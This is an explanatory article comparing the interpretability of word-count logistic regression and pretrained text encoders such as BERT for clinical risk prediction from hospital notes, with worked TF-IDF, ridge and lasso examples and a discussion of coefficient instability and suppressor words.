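# Interpretability of word-count linear models and pretrained text encoders in clinical prediction

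## Clinical notes, risk prediction and what "interpretable" can mean

Clinical risk prediction means estimating, from a patient's record, the probability of an outcome such as death in hospital or readmission within a month. Much of the record is free text, including the notes clinicians write throughout a stay. A statistical model can turn a note into a risk score in two ways. A bag-of-words model counts the words, ignores their order and multiplies each count by a fixed weight. An encoder, a neural network such as BERT already trained on a large body of text, converts the note into a list of numbers, and a final step turns those numbers into the score. Anyone can look up the weight that a bag-of-words model gives to "hospice", but the encoder's numbers are not labelled with what they represent.

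A hospital choosing between a bag-of-words model and a pretrained text encoder needs to know which one its clinicians can check. The usual answer is the bag-of-words model because it is linear, but linearity alone is not enough to support that answer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), places linear models in the most interpretable group, with rule sets and decision trees, and deep networks at the opposite end. It adds that a linear model's interpretability also depends on its size, how correlated its inputs are, and whether those inputs mean anything to a person. A model with a weight for every word in a hospital's vocabulary is very large, and its inputs overlap heavily.

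### The notes and where they come from

Hospitals have had structured electronic forms for decades, but clinicians still write prose to each other. A discharge summary describes why the patient came in, the medical history, the course of the stay and the final diagnoses. A radiology report is shorter and follows a template that covers the reason for the scan, earlier scans for comparison, the findings and an overall impression.

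Much of the research on predicting from such notes uses MIMIC, a set of public, de-identified databases from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers get access after completing a training course and signing a data agreement. Many of the standard experiments use MIMIC-III. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes it as covering 38,597 adults who spent time in intensive care between 2001 and 2012, over 49,785 hospital admissions, 11.5% of which ended in death. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, extends beyond intensive care. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports in-hospital mortality of 2.1% over all admissions, compared with 11.6% for intensive-care stays. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) adds the accompanying text,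 which consists of 331,794 discharge summaries and over 2.3 million radiology reports. A separate collection, *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), pairs 227,835 chest X-ray studies with the radiologists' reports.

To de-identify the discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, its curators replaced each name or other identifier with three underscores and removed the "Social History" and "Discharge Instructions" sections. Housing and family support could well affect who is readmitted, and a model trained on these summaries will have less information about either than the hospital's own staff. The patients are also mostly insured and urban, according to *The Power of Open Health Data*, a 2026 study of how researchers use such databases. A word weight learned at one hospital may partly reflect that hospital's abbreviations and habits.

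Four prediction targets recur in this literature. *ClinicalBERT* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2019) predicted readmission within 30 days, from either the discharge summary or the first few days of intensive-care notes. *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) used the same task and added three more: death in hospital, predicted from the first 48 hours of notes; phenotypes, which are groups of diagnoses that researchers derive from billing codes; and twelve labels for chest X-ray reports, such as "edema" or "fracture", which a program assigns automatically.

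Only readmission and death are future events. The X-ray labels describe what the radiologist has already written, and McInerney and colleagues noticed that the report often states the label outright. A high score on the X-ray task therefore shows that a model can identify findings in a report, not that it can predict outcomes. The task also favours any method that can rely on a single word.

### One formula for both models

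Logistic regression turns a list of feature values $x_1, \dots, x_d$ into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each $w_j$ is a coefficient, a fixed weight that training assigns to one feature, and $b$ is a constant. The product $w_jx_j$ is that feature's contribution to one patient's score. The function $\sigma$ converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of −2 gives about 12%, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

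McInerney and colleagues write both models this way. In the bag-of-words model, the $x$ values are word counts, or counts reweighted by TF-IDF so that words found in many documents count for less. One version has 30,000 of them. In the BERT model, the $x$ values are the 768 numbers in the encoder's dense output. The last step is linear in both models, and BERT's has far fewer weights. This doesn't make BERT the more interpretable model, because its $x$ values have no meaning. McInerney and colleagues place linear models over tens of thousands of words in "an intermediate space" between small models over clinical features and neural models with opaque features.

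Researchers mostly compare such models by AUROC. For 30-day readmission, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who came back a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. In MIMIC-III, a rule that predicts survival for everybody is right for 88.5% of admissions, but its AUROC is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability doesn't change it. A model with an excellent AUROC can therefore still predict a 40% risk of death for a group of patients of whom 20% die.

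### Several things under one word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, criticized researchers for often calling models "interpretable" without defining the word, and distinguished several of its meanings.

The strictest sense of "interpretable" is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and weights and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. Experimenters use a measurable version, which is how well people can predict the model's output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a logistic regression that a judge could work through mentally. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison, from five yes-or-no facts about age and prior arrests. Four of them each add a point, and one, being 40 or older, subtracts a point. The totals run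 from −1 to 4, and the matching risks from 11.9% to 95.3%.

Nobody can take in a linear model with 30,000 words at once. Lipton concluded that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", and that a linear model with enough inputs could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. But Lipton also separates the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A bag-of-words model can be large and still need little work per prediction, because most words are absent from any given note. The MIMIC-CXR team annotated a sample of X-ray reports that averaged 145 words. A prediction from a report of that length is a sum of at most 145 or so products, which is tedious but possible to work out with a calculator. That is still far more than anyone can hold in mind at once; Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle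 about seven items, give or take two.

A weaker demand is decomposability, meaning that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Word counts meet this demand at least formally, since everyone knows what "the word *dialysis* occurs three times" means, but the encoder's 768 numbers do not. Lipton warned against taking the weights at face value even when the inputs are easy to understand. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Lipton also lists transparency of the training algorithm, where linear models have a clear advantage because their training provably reaches a unique solution, although this will reassure statisticians more than doctors.

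The remaining two ideas concern explanations rather than models. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computes, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Expert approval doesn't prove it either, because an expert who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible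 but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for someone who takes it to be the model's reasoning.

Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next, so measuring faithfulness remains an open problem. A linear model avoids most of this difficulty because its contributions and the constant add up exactly to the score, which anyone can check.

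### Rudin's argument, and what it needs

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions people should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Her first objection is that the explanations can't be completely faithful. An explanation of a black box is typically a second, simpler model, and if it matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when.

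An explanation model can match the original model's outputs perfectly and still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race contributed to the fitted model's predictions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so the fitted model could use race even if COMPAS does not. Explanations can also leave out too much. For one photograph, a map of the image regions that a network relied on looked almost the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Similarly, highlighting "pneumonia" in a note does not show how the network used the words "no evidence of" before it.

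Rudin denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, provided the data are structured and the features naturally meaningful. For images and sound, which arrive as raw pixels and waveforms, Rudin grants that the choice of algorithm matters. Clinical notes fall between these cases, because a word means more than a pixel but less than "creatinine above 2". The nearest case in Rudin's own work is a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where the data included free-text trouble tickets. On a fixed dataset the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the most accurate predictors were sparse models over meaningful features that the team built up over repeated rounds. That result is encouraging for features that people construct out of text, but it provides little evidence about raw word counts.

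The argument relies mainly on faithfulness. For the sort of model Rudin recommends, it also relies on simulatability (few terms) and decomposability (meaningful terms). A bag-of-words model is faithful, and its terms are meaningful to some extent, but it has too many of them. Rudin does allow for large models if the explanation of each case is short. For example, a lender might use hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan, but a refused applicant needs to see only the rule that applied. A weighted sum can't be shortened in this way, because every word in the note with a non-zero weight changes the score. A list of the ten largest contributions is therefore a summary, and its faithfulness depends on how much of the total lies outside it.

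Jacovi and Goldberg accept Rudin's premise that an explanation of a black box loses information, but they call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and think it more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. They also don't accept that a method is "inherently interpretable" without evidence. Some researchers had described attention weights, which set how much an encoder draws on each word, in this way until tests cast doubt on the claim. Huang and colleagues had offered these weights as a way to interpret ClinicalBERT's predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg disagree with Rudin about whether a user can tolerate an explanation with a known error rate, and the answer surely depends on what the explanation is for.

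### What a hospital wants an explanation for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, asked ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto what they need from an interpretable model, using imagined cases in which a model raises an unexpected alarm. The clinicians wanted to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, to compare the model's features with their own judgement, and to know where the model falls short, for instance because it lacks part of the patient's history. They also asked which features were important for the individual patient and across the population. The interviews give examples of what clinicians ask, but they are weaker evidence of how common those requests are, because the sample was only ten people already familiar with such tools and none of the imagined models worked mainly from long notes.

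Before a model goes into use, someone should audit it as a whole. Lipton retells the standard example, from Rich Caruana and colleagues, of a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model for triage would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. If the weight on asthma is visible, any doctor who reads it can see the danger. This explanation is useful because it is both faithful to the model and medically implausible. The clinicians in Toronto wanted to see features that align with evidence-based practice, but a method tuned to that preference could hide the asthma weight.

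Checking a single prediction requires less interpretability, because only one patient's features matter and the explanation may only need to direct an expert to the right evidence. McInerney and colleagues showed their radiologist co-author a report that their model had labelled as edema, which contradicted the reference label. The features that contributed most, "alveolar filling process" and "alveolar fluid", described the report accurately but more often indicate pneumonia or other causes. The radiologist then read the report itself and decided that the model was right and the reference label was wrong.

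Finding errors in the model is a related use. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed in the image, which indicates the type of machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. A model trained on MIMIC-CXR could make the same error, since about a third of the images there come from portable examinations. Rudin remarks that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem, which concedes that a rough explanation of a black box may be enough to catch an error that large.

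The last and most demanding use is learning about the disease. Lipton hoped that interpreting a model could suggest hypotheses for scientists to test, as a simple regression might flag the link between smoking and lung cancer. He thought linear models had the better record here, though he knew of no theoretical reason why they should. But an accurate explanation of how a model predicts doesn't by itself explain a patient's illness. Rudin makes the same point about purely predictive models, whose important variables need not be causes. Clinical notes add a further difficulty because they record what clinicians chose to write down. In intensive care, the phrase "family meeting" may well predict death even though the meetings don't cause it.

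## How a linear model over word counts makes and explains a prediction

Logistic regression needs the same number of inputs for every patient, but one note may have twenty words and another two thousand. A bag-of-words model solves this by using a fixed vocabulary. It represents each note as a row of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, and each number depends on how often that word occurs in the note. When a patient has several notes, *Efficient Representations of Clinical Text* (Dubois, Romano and colleagues, 2018) adds the notes' rows together.

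### Splitting the text and choosing the vocabulary

Software first has to split the note into words. *Feature extraction*, part of the user guide to the Python library scikit-learn, describes a default rule that ignores capitalization, treats punctuation as a space and discards anything shorter than two characters. This rule works for ordinary prose but can lose test results in clinical notes. It splits "K 6.2", a high potassium reading, into "K", "6" and "2", and discards all three. Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2023), in *The added value of text from Dutch general practitioner notes*, deliberately removed every digit, so their models could use a test result only if somebody had described it in words.

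Counting single words also loses their order. In the scikit-learn guide's example, "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" produce identical rows. Adding pairs of neighbouring words to the vocabulary separates them, because only the question contains the pair "is this". In clinical text, pairs give a phrase like "sinus bradycardia" (a slow but regular heartbeat) its own weight, and they capture some negations, such as "no fracture". Ong, Orfanoudaki and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning and natural language processing methods to identify ischemic stroke*, joined the words in common phrases before counting, so that "middle cerebral artery" became one word.

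Word pairs make the vocabulary much larger, so researchers usually trim it by frequency. Seinen's group dropped words that occurred in more than 80% of documents or fewer than 0.1%. *Validation of Prediction Models for Critical Care Outcomes Using Natural Language Processing* kept only the 1,000 most frequent terms at each hospital site. *Incorporating natural language processing-derived features from pathology reports into machine learning models* points out that a model with more words than patients can fit chance patterns in the training data, while keeping too few words discards some that carry real signal.

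Mahbub, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Unstructured clinical notes within the 24 hours since admission*, measured how much a larger vocabulary improves prediction. They used first-day notes from 33,740 adult intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III to predict who would die during the second day. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.839 with 1,000 words and word pairs, 0.864 with 5,000, 0.867 with 10,000 and 0.872 with 50,000. They chose 5,000 to save computing time. That seems sensible for interpretability too, since the other 45,000 weights raised the AUROC by only 0.008. The test set contained about 100 deaths, so even that gain could be due to chance.

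The vocabulary is fixed once training ends. A new drug name or an unfamiliar misspelling has no position in the row of word counts, so it does not affect the score.

### TF-IDF and length normalisation

Raw counts give common words a lot of influence. In a two-sentence radiology report that Ong and colleagues use as an illustration, "stroke" and "is" both have a count of 2. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, multiplies each count by a number that is larger for rarer words. In scikit-learn's default version, the value for word $t$ in note $d$ is

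$$\text{tfidf}(t,d) = m_{t,d} \times \left(\ln\frac{1+n}{1+n_t} + 1\right)$$

where $m_{t,d}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the note, $n$ is the number of training notes and $n_t$ is the number of those notes that contain the word. Suppose there are 9,999 training notes. "Patient" occurs in all of them, so its multiplier is $\ln 1 + 1 = 1$. "Metastatic" occurs in 999, which gives $\ln 10 + 1 \approx 3.3$, and "hospice" in 99, which gives $\ln 100 + 1 \approx 5.6$. One mention of "hospice" therefore counts for as much as five or six mentions of "patient". The 1 at the end is there, according to scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, so that words found in every document keep some value instead of dropping to zero. Note that the formula doesn't use the outcome at all. It measures how rare a word is, and a rare word may be a useless one.

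The software then usually normalises for length by dividing each TF-IDF value in the note by the square root of the sum of all the squared values. Suppose a short note mentions "patient" three times and "metastatic" and "hospice" once each, giving values of 3, 3.3 and 5.6. Dividing each by about 7.2 gives final values of 0.42, 0.46 and 0.78. Pasting the whole note in twice would double every count but leave the final values unchanged. This is useful for hospital notes, because a longer note does not always mean a sicker patient. Normalisation also makes each word's value depend on everything else in the note.

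Some models instead record only whether a word is present. When Seinen and colleagues tested logistic regression on practices that used different record software, it did slightly better with these yes-or-no features than with TF-IDF. Yes-or-no features are also easier to interpret. In Seinen and colleagues' model of which older patients would soon have an end-of-life conversation with their doctor, the Dutch word for lung carcinoma had a coefficient of 0.662. Its presence adds 0.662 to any patient's score, regardless of the length of the notes, and multiplies the predicted odds of that conversation by about 1.9.

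### How training sets the weights

Training searches for the coefficients that give high probability to what actually happened to the patients in the training data. With thousands of words this goes wrong without some restraint. If "zoster" occurs in the notes of one patient, who died, then raising its coefficient always improves the fit for that patient and costs nothing elsewhere, so the coefficient can grow without limit. The standard remedy is to add a penalty on large coefficients. If $L(w)$ is the error on the training data, the two common versions minimise

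$$\text{ridge (L2):}\quad L(w) + \lambda\sum_j w_j^2 \qquad\qquad \text{lasso (L1):}\quad L(w) + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

The researcher chooses $\lambda$, usually by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on patients held out of training.

Ridge penalizes the squares of the coefficients and lasso penalizes their absolute values, which leads to very different lists of coefficients. With $\lambda = 1$, halving a coefficient of 2 reduces the penalty by 3 under ridge and by 1 under lasso. Halving a coefficient of 0.02 reduces it by 0.0003 under ridge and by 0.01 under lasso. Ridge therefore shrinks large coefficients strongly but pushes small ones toward zero only weakly, so they hardly ever reach it. Lasso pushes equally hard at every size, so a word gets a coefficient of exactly zero if moving it away from zero would improve the fit by less than it adds to the penalty.

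In scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a ridge-penalised logistic regression sorts newsgroup posts into four topics using 5,316 words, all with non-zero weights. Lasso is better for producing a list short enough to read, and *Automated Medical Records Review for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* used it to pick out the useful phrases from all the one-, two- and three-word phrases in the notes. But a zero weight from lasso doesn't show that a word is unrelated to the outcome, since lasso may have kept another word that usually occurs with it. The elastic net combines the two penalties, and *Natural language processing models for predicting treatment outcomes* applied it to texts from patients in online therapy.

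The penalty is also why TF-IDF changes a linear model's predictions, if we ignore length normalisation. Without a penalty, training could cancel the multiplier of 5.6 on "hospice" by making its coefficient 5.6 times smaller, and the predictions would be the same as with raw counts. With a penalty, the smaller coefficient incurs a smaller penalty, so TF-IDF lets rare words influence the score with less penalty, whether or not they predict the outcome.

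### A prediction worked through

Suppose a trained model predicts death in hospital, and a note contains three words with non-zero coefficients. The numbers are invented, and "ambulating" means walking.

| Term | Coefficient | TF-IDF value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | | −2.2 |
| metastatic | 1.5 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| hospice | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| ambulating | −1.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
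| **Score** | | | **−1.2** |

The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability of $1/(1+e^{1.2}) \approx 0.23$. Removing the contribution of "hospice" while keeping everything else fixed lowers the score to −2.2 and the probability to about 0.10, so "hospice" accounts for 13 percentage points of risk in this note.

In another note, if the intercept and the other contributions summed to 0 instead of −2.2, the same +1.0 would raise the probability by more, from 0.50 to 0.73, or 23 points. The effect on probability varies because contributions add to the score, which the sigmoid converts to a probability nonlinearly. "Hospice" multiplies the odds by 2.7 in both notes, so odds are the safer unit for comparing patients.

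The intercept of −2.2 is the score of a note that contains none of the weighted words. An absent word contributes nothing to the score. A nurse might worry that nobody has written "ambulating" about a patient after a week in bed, but the table cannot show this, because it gives each word's contribution relative to an empty note rather than a typical one.

Whether a model's output can be read as a risk also depends on how the model was trained. In the study by Mahbub and colleagues, 502 patients, or 1.5%, died on the second day, and the researchers weighted the training data so that the deaths counted for as much in total as the survivals. This common way of handling rare outcomes pushes the predicted probabilities of death far above 1.5%, and the AUROC does not reflect this shift. The contributions still add up to the score, but 0.23 from such a model would not mean a 23% risk. The researchers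 also coded survival as 1 and death as 0, so reassuring words such as "unremarkable" and "weaned" have positive coefficients, while words like "herniation" and "unresponsive" have negative ones.

### Deleting a word from the model or from the note

The subtraction above kept the other TF-IDF values fixed, which is equivalent to setting the coefficient of "hospice" to zero. The word stays in the note and still counts towards its length. Deleting the word would instead shorten the note and increase every remaining TF-IDF value.

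"Ambulating" shows the difference. The squares of the three values in the table are 0.16, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 0.66. After normalisation the total for the whole note must be 1, so the note's other words, whose coefficients are all zero, make up the remaining 0.34. Setting the coefficient of "ambulating" to zero gives a score of −2.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 = −0.6 and a probability of 0.35. Deleting the word from the note leaves squares that add up to 0.75, so the software divides the remaining values by $\sqrt{0.75}$, which makes them about 15% larger. The two positive contributions grow from 1.6 to 1.85, the score becomes −0.35 and the probability is 0.41. A clinician who asks "what if the note hadn't said this?" should get 0.41, and simple subtraction gives 0.35. (Deleting "hospice" hides the problem, because the contributions of the two remaining words, +0.6 and −0.6, cancel out at any scale.)

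Because of normalisation, words with a coefficient of zero can also change the prediction. Suppose someone pastes standard hospital text into the same note, and all the words in it have zero coefficients and were not already in the note. If this doubles the sum of the squares before normalisation, every value shrinks by about 29%, the total of the three contributions falls from 1.0 to 0.71, and the probability drops from 0.23 to 0.18. The pasted text would not appear in any list of contributions. Raw counts and yes-or-no features don't have this problem.

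### What is exact

For a given row of TF-IDF values, the table accounts for the prediction exactly and completely. The coefficients are the same for every patient, so a hospital needs to check the coefficient on "hospice" only once, although the word's contribution will vary with its TF-IDF value in each note.

A person can also edit the model by hand. If the doctors in the pneumonia example had found a negative weight on "asthma", they could have set it to zero and calculated exactly how each patient's score would change. This might not have fixed the problem, because the other weights would stay the same, and words common in the notes of asthma patients, such as the names of inhalers, may carry part of the same pattern.

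Explanation methods for black-box models have to estimate contributions indirectly. LIME, one popular method, makes thousands of copies of a text with random words deleted, runs the model on each and fits a small linear model to the results. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what LIME produces when the model is itself linear over normalised TF-IDF values. Each word's result is approximately 1.36 times its coefficient times its TF-IDF value, which is the contribution in the table multiplied by a constant. In their formula, the constant differs from 1 because, under length normalisation, deleting some words enlarges the values of the rest. The derivation assumes many copies, all weighted equally, and a text in which no single word dominates, but it closely matched LIME's output at its default settings on a real example. This is reassuring about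 LIME, but it also means that LIME is unnecessary for a linear bag-of-words model, because multiplying each coefficient by its TF-IDF value gives the contributions directly.

### Global and local readings

A global reading describes the model across all patients, usually as a list of words ranked by coefficient size. A local reading, such as the table of contributions, describes one prediction. The two can disagree completely, and the ranked list is the easiest to misinterpret.

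The size of a coefficient alone doesn't show how important a feature is, because a coefficient gives the effect of one unit and features vary by different amounts. In a model of American wages in scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, the largest coefficient, ignoring signs, is 0.117, for not belonging to a union. The coefficient for a year of work experience is only 0.035, but experience varies over several decades, while union membership is a yes-or-no feature. When each coefficient is multiplied by the standard deviation of its feature, as the guide recommends, the result for experience is roughly ten times as large as the result for union membership.

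The differences are more extreme with words. Suppose "ECMO", a machine that takes over from a failing heart or lungs, has a coefficient of 3.0 and occurs in 1 in 1,000 notes, where its TF-IDF value is 0.3. "Intubated" has a coefficient of 0.5 and occurs in 400 in 1,000 notes, where its value is 0.1. Which word matters more?

| Measure | ECMO | intubated |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 3.0 | 0.5 |
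| Coefficient × standard deviation | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Average contribution over all notes | 0.0009 | 0.020 |
| Average contribution where the word occurs | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The coefficient for "ECMO" is six times as large as the one for "intubated". Averaged over all notes, however, "intubated" contributes about 22 times as much to the score, and the standard deviations of the two words' contributions are nearly equal. For the one patient on ECMO, "ECMO" adds 0.9 to the score, far more than "intubated" adds for any patient.

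In *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025) trained a ridge model on phrases from over 72,000 German applications for care benefits and ranked the phrases in two ways. The first method multiplied each coefficient by the phrase's average TF-IDF value over the training data, which favoured common phrases. The second method computed each phrase's contribution to the prediction for each application, then averaged only over the applications where the phrase counted in favour of the prediction, which favoured rare phrases. Both lists are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them, labelled "most important features", will get a skewed view of the model.

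How to rank a model's words depends on the kind of flaw one is looking for. Ranking them by average contribution is good at exposing flaws that affect many predictions a little. When scikit-learn ranks the words in its newsgroup model this way, "caltech" is among the top five for the atheism group. The word came from the email addresses of people quoted in the posts, so the model was partly classifying posts by who had taken part in the discussion instead of by topic. The same ranking can miss a dangerous weight on an uncommon word. If few pneumonia patients have asthma, "asthma" will rank low by average contribution, and an auditor would have a better chance of finding its weight by sorting the words by coefficient.

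## What a coefficient means when words occur together

In the textbook interpretation, the coefficient of "asthma" is how much the score changes when the count of "asthma" rises by one and every other word count stays the same. Salih and Wang (2024) object in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* that this condition is unrealistic when the inputs are correlated, which they consider especially common in health data. A doctor who adds "asthma" to a note will often add "wheeze" or "inhaler" too, but the coefficient gives the change in score for adding "asthma" alone.

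When the vocabulary includes word pairs, it can be impossible to change one count while holding the others fixed. Suppose a model over raw counts has coefficients of 1.5 for "fracture", 0 for "no" and −1.8 for "no fracture". Each use of "no fracture" also counts as a use of "fracture", so the phrase lowers the score by 0.3 (1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3). A reader who looks up only "fracture" would expect the phrase to raise the score.

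Salih and Wang also argue that a linear model can't explain an individual case because its coefficients are averages over all patients. That goes too far, since the contributions to one patient's score are easy to compute and add up exactly. They still add up when words are correlated, but a reader can conclude less from them.

### Words that always appear together

The extreme case is a pair of words that never occur apart. Suppose "ejection" and "fraction" occur equally often in every note, always as part of "ejection fraction", the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. Both words then have the same value $x$, and together they add

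$$w_1x + w_2x = (w_1 + w_2)\,x$$

to the score. If the best total weight is 2, any two coefficients that sum to 2 give identical predictions. The data can't favour one split over another, so the choice depends on the penalty:

| Coefficients | Ridge penalty | Lasso penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 and −10 | 244 | 22 |

When "ejection" and "fraction" always occur together, ridge splits the weight equally between them. Lasso rules out large weights of opposite sign, but its penalty is the same whichever word carries the weight, so the word the software keeps can depend on the order of the columns. In real notes the two words would almost always occur together, and small differences between samples of patients would determine which one is kept. A hospital that retrains its lasso model every year could find "ejection" at 2.0 one year and "fraction" at 2.0 the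 next. The predictions would change only for the few notes that contain one word without the other.

Ridge gives a steadier list, but it makes the phrase look less important than it is. Two words at 1.0 each rank below a single word at 1.5, although together they add 2.0. Splitting also reduces the penalty, from 2² = 4 for a weight of 2 on one word to 5 × 0.4² = 0.8 when ridge spreads that weight over five words that always appear together. Words in standard hospital text appear together in this way. If a template sentence happens to predict the outcome, ridge can give it a large total weight in pieces too small to stand out in a ranked list.

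### How much the lists move

Researchers usually measure this instability by drawing many random samples from the same patients, with replacement, and retraining the model on each. *LASSO regression-based machine learning model for differentiating spinal tuberculosis, pyogenic spondylitis* did this 1,000 times with 50 clinical variables. Lasso kept 25 variables on average, but the number ranged from 13 to all 50. In *Renal Cell Carcinoma Texture Analysis With the KiTS23 Dataset*, which used measurements from kidney scans, lasso chose six features for the main model, but it chose even the most stable of them in only 111 of 200 retrained models. Still, five of the six were among the six that lasso chose most often.

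*Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026) contains a likely case of one near-duplicate replacing another. Lasso first selected four genes, including IGFBP5.1. On resampled data it sometimes selected IGFBP5, whose correlation with IGFBP5.1 is 0.978. Another of the original four, PRC1, had a coefficient clearly different from zero under the main methods of estimating its uncertainty, so some genes in an unstable selection can still be well supported.

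One study found something similar in text, using a different kind of model. *Quantitative Analysis of Narrative Reports of Psychedelic Drugs* (2012) trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to tell from 1,000 written reports which of ten drugs the writer had taken. A selection procedure cut the 22,440 different words in the reports to 110 without losing accuracy (46.2%, against 45.5% with all of them). Over 200 resampled datasets, the procedure picked the median word again 77% of the time, but it picked a quarter of the words again only about half the time or less. A linear model over clinical notes might select words more or less consistently. Still, the result suggests that a reader should treat a list of selected words as one of several that would have predicted about equally well.

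More data helps lasso choose between similar features, but it can't separate exact duplicates. In a toy example from *S-LIME* (2021), 1,000 samples were too few to establish which of two similar features lasso should add next, but larger samples were enough. Another remedy, which *Stabilized COre gene and Pathway Election uncovers pan-cancer shared pathways* applied to genes, is to train lasso on many subsamples and keep only the features that most of the models select. This also works badly for duplicates. If lasso picks "ejection" in half the models and "fraction" in the other half, a threshold of 60% discards both.

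### A large weight on an unrelated word

"Ejection" and "fraction" both predict the outcome, so either one belongs on the list. But a word can also get a large coefficient when it has no relation to the outcome.

Suppose the outcome depends on how much pain a patient complains of, and the hospital's software inserts the phrase "pain scale" into every nursing assessment. The count of "pain" is then $S + D$, where $S$ is the number of real complaints and $D$ the number of template mentions. The count of "scale" is $D$ alone. One patient's notes contain "pain" six times and "scale" five times, which means one complaint. Another's contain "pain" four times and "scale" never, which means four complaints. Ranking the two patients by "pain" puts them in the wrong order, and subtracting the template mentions corrects it:

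$$f = x_{\text{pain}} - x_{\text{scale}} = (S + D) - D = S$$

This model predicts the outcome perfectly, and its coefficient for "scale" is −1, the same size as the one for "pain" but with the opposite sign. If $S$ and $D$ are independent, "scale" has no predictive value by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature. If $S$ and $D$ also have a variance of 1, the count of "pain" alone has a correlation of about 0.71 with $S$, and including "scale" raises this to 1. A method that trains for accuracy is therefore likely to keep "scale".

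The example adapts one from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, where one sensor records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat and a second records only the heartbeat. They also show that the unrelated feature can get the larger weight. The same happens here if the template prints "pain" twice for each "scale". The count of "pain" becomes $S + 2D$, so the perfect model has a coefficient of 1 for "pain" and −2 for "scale".

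Real notes probably contain few suppressors this pure. Nurses assess sicker patients more often, so $D$ would probably have some relation to most outcomes. The coefficient of "scale" would then combine the word's own relation to the outcome with the correction it makes to "pain", and a reader could not separate the two from the coefficient alone.

### The covariance pattern

Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each coefficient with the covariance between the feature and the model's score. They call the result an activation pattern:

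$$a_j = \text{Cov}(x_j, f(x))$$

For the two words, with $S$ and $D$ independent and of variance 1, this gives

$$\text{Cov}(x_{\text{pain}}, f) = \text{Cov}(S + D,\, S) = \text{Var}(S) + \text{Cov}(D, S) = 1$$

$$\text{Cov}(x_{\text{scale}}, f) = \text{Cov}(D,\, S) = 0$$

The pattern correctly shows that "pain" rises with the predicted risk and "scale" does not. It is easy to compute, since it needs only the training notes and their scores. It also solves the problem of duplicates, because "ejection" and "fraction" have the same values in every note and therefore the same covariance with the score, whichever of them lasso kept.

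Haufe and colleagues compared weights with activation patterns on simulated data with 64 features, a weak signal and a strong distractor. Across 100 datasets, the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. Adding a penalty raised the correlation to 0.65 for lasso and 0.76 for ridge. The activation patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 and varied much less between datasets. Penalties did not remove the problem, because a sparse model may still need the suppressor to predict well.

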